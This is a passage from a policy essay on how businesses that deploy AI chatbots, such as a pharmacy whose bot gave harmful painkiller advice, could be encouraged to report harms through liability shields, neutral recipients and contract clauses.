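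Coordinated disclosure works best when a flaw is easy to reproduce and a patch removes it, but a model's bad answers are often hard to reproduce or patch. It also relies on someone with the skill and interest to look for flaws. It would suit the consumer group that tested FoloToy's bear, but the daughter in the pharmacy case is reporting an injury and can't wait 90 days for a reply.

### Protection from liability

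In November 2026 the White House's AI task force recommended that federal agencies give companies at least 12 months of "regulatory flexibility" if they voluntarily report cybersecurity vulnerabilities and incidents in good faith. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a newsletter from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that the task force wanted clearer and less repetitive reporting rules, and more protection from punishment for operators of critical infrastructure.

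The November offer was gentler than the task force's message to AI developers a month earlier, which Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." The offer was for companies that suffer AI-driven attacks, such as banks and power companies, whether or not they build anything with AI.

A memo of 7 December gives agencies 12 months to encourage voluntary reports and propose ways to reduce the legal risk of making them (Stan, 2026, *President Donald Trump memo gives agencies 12 months to boost cyber threat*). Companies remain responsible for repairing the weaknesses they report.

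None of this would do much for the pharmacy. Its chatbot's bad advice is not a cybersecurity incident, and the reports would go to the government, not to the model developer. Agencies can relax their own enforcement, but they can't normally stop an injured person from suing. Congress can, and a 2015 law already protects companies that share cyber threat data. That protection is due to run out on 11 December unless Congress extends it, as DiMolfetta (2026), in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, reported in November. Banks, utilities and other industries want it to last until 2035. (Stan's article on the memo instead describes the protection as having lapsed in January.)

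If reporting a harm to the developer gave the pharmacy broad immunity from lawsuits, the father would pay for his own hospital stay, and the pharmacy would have less reason to prevent the next bleed. A narrower rule would protect only the report, so the father could still sue the pharmacy over its conduct. Under a 2005 US law on patient safety, hospitals can send analyses of their mistakes to approved organisations, and injured patients generally can't use those analyses in court, though they can still use their medical records. A similar rule for the chatbot would protect the pharmacy's message to the developer but not the conversation, the system prompt or the complaint.

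Under Rule 407 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence, an injured person can't use a later safety improvement to prove that the earlier product was defective or the company negligent. A developer can therefore add a filter after the first report of harm without giving the first victim evidence of fault. The rule doesn't keep the report itself out of evidence, and it doesn't help a developer that received a report and did nothing.

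### A neutral recipient

Deployers might report harms more freely to an organisation that neither competes with them nor controls their access to a model. The organisation could remove deployers' names, compare the reports and tell the developer only about patterns across them. The coordination centre that researchers proposed for flaw reports could do this, though reports of injuries would require more care with medical details.

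Existing information-sharing bodies cover other subjects. Frontier Model Forum members exchange information about attacks on models, weaknesses in their safeguards and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. An application's wrong advice about a painkiller falls outside that scope, which the forum keeps narrow so that the teams involved get information they can use. The forum reports safety improvements from the first year. The six companies in the pilot are large developers and hosts, not the small businesses that build on their services. The US government's new "Gold Eagle" clearinghouse, which the Treasury manages, collects reports of software vulnerabilities, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a law firm's alert.

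BSA opposes making governments the usual recipients of harm reports. It argues that a new system would use up scarce public money, put sensitive business information on government computers that may be less secure, and collect many near misses that need no action. The last point is the weakest, since near misses can reveal a fault before it injures anyone. The concern about confidentiality is more serious, because deployers won't send reports if they doubt the reports will stay confidential.

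Others see more value in a public system. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) recommend adverse event reporting because even perfect safety rules can't prevent every harm. They expect existing regulators to be able to act on many of the problems the reports reveal. Hoefer argues that AI harms will be easier to deal with if everyone works from a shared factual record. A U.S. Senate bill from July 2026, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, aims to improve the tracking of safety and security incidents. In Britain, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists mandatory incident reporting and liability among ten gaps in the rules for AI.

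A central recipient would still need the power or the staff to investigate. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, from the research organisation GovAI, points out that OpenAI notified EU authorities about the attack on Hugging Face, but that the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. Californian officials said the same incident fell below their state's reporting threshold. A neutral body for deployers' reports could likewise receive some reports it can't follow up and never receive others.

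### A duty in the contract

A developer could avoid waiting for legislation by requiring deployers to report serious injuries, and could promise in the same clause not to suspend a deployer merely for reporting. The earlier example shows why the promise matters. This table applies possible remedies to the small deployer that expected to save $5,000 from a repair:

| Remedy | Expected cost of reporting | Would it report? |
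|---|---|---|
| None | $21,000 | No |
| Courts can't use the report | $11,000 | No |
| The developer can't or won't suspend the deployer for reporting | $13,000 | No |
| Both protections | $3,000 | Yes |

A neutral recipient that withheld the deployer's name would have much the same effect as a promise not to suspend it.

Without the two protections, a duty to report would have to be enforced with penalties. The deployer in the example would lose $16,000 by reporting. If the developer discovered one concealed injury in ten, the penalty would have to exceed $160,000 for concealment to cost more, on average, than reporting. Few small businesses would sign a contract with that penalty when they could switch to another model. With both protections in place, the duty would need no penalty and would serve mainly as a reminder to report and a guide to doing so.

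The developer also has to want the reports. It would have to pay people to read them, and each report would make it harder to claim that it hadn't known about a harm. If only one developer adopted the reporting duty, it would collect the most evidence against itself while its competitors stayed ignorant, and some customers would leave for a supplier that asked less of them. Developers might accept the duty more readily if a law or an industry standard imposed it on all of them. If the EU's AI Office included the clause in its voluntary model contract terms, asking for it could at least become normal.
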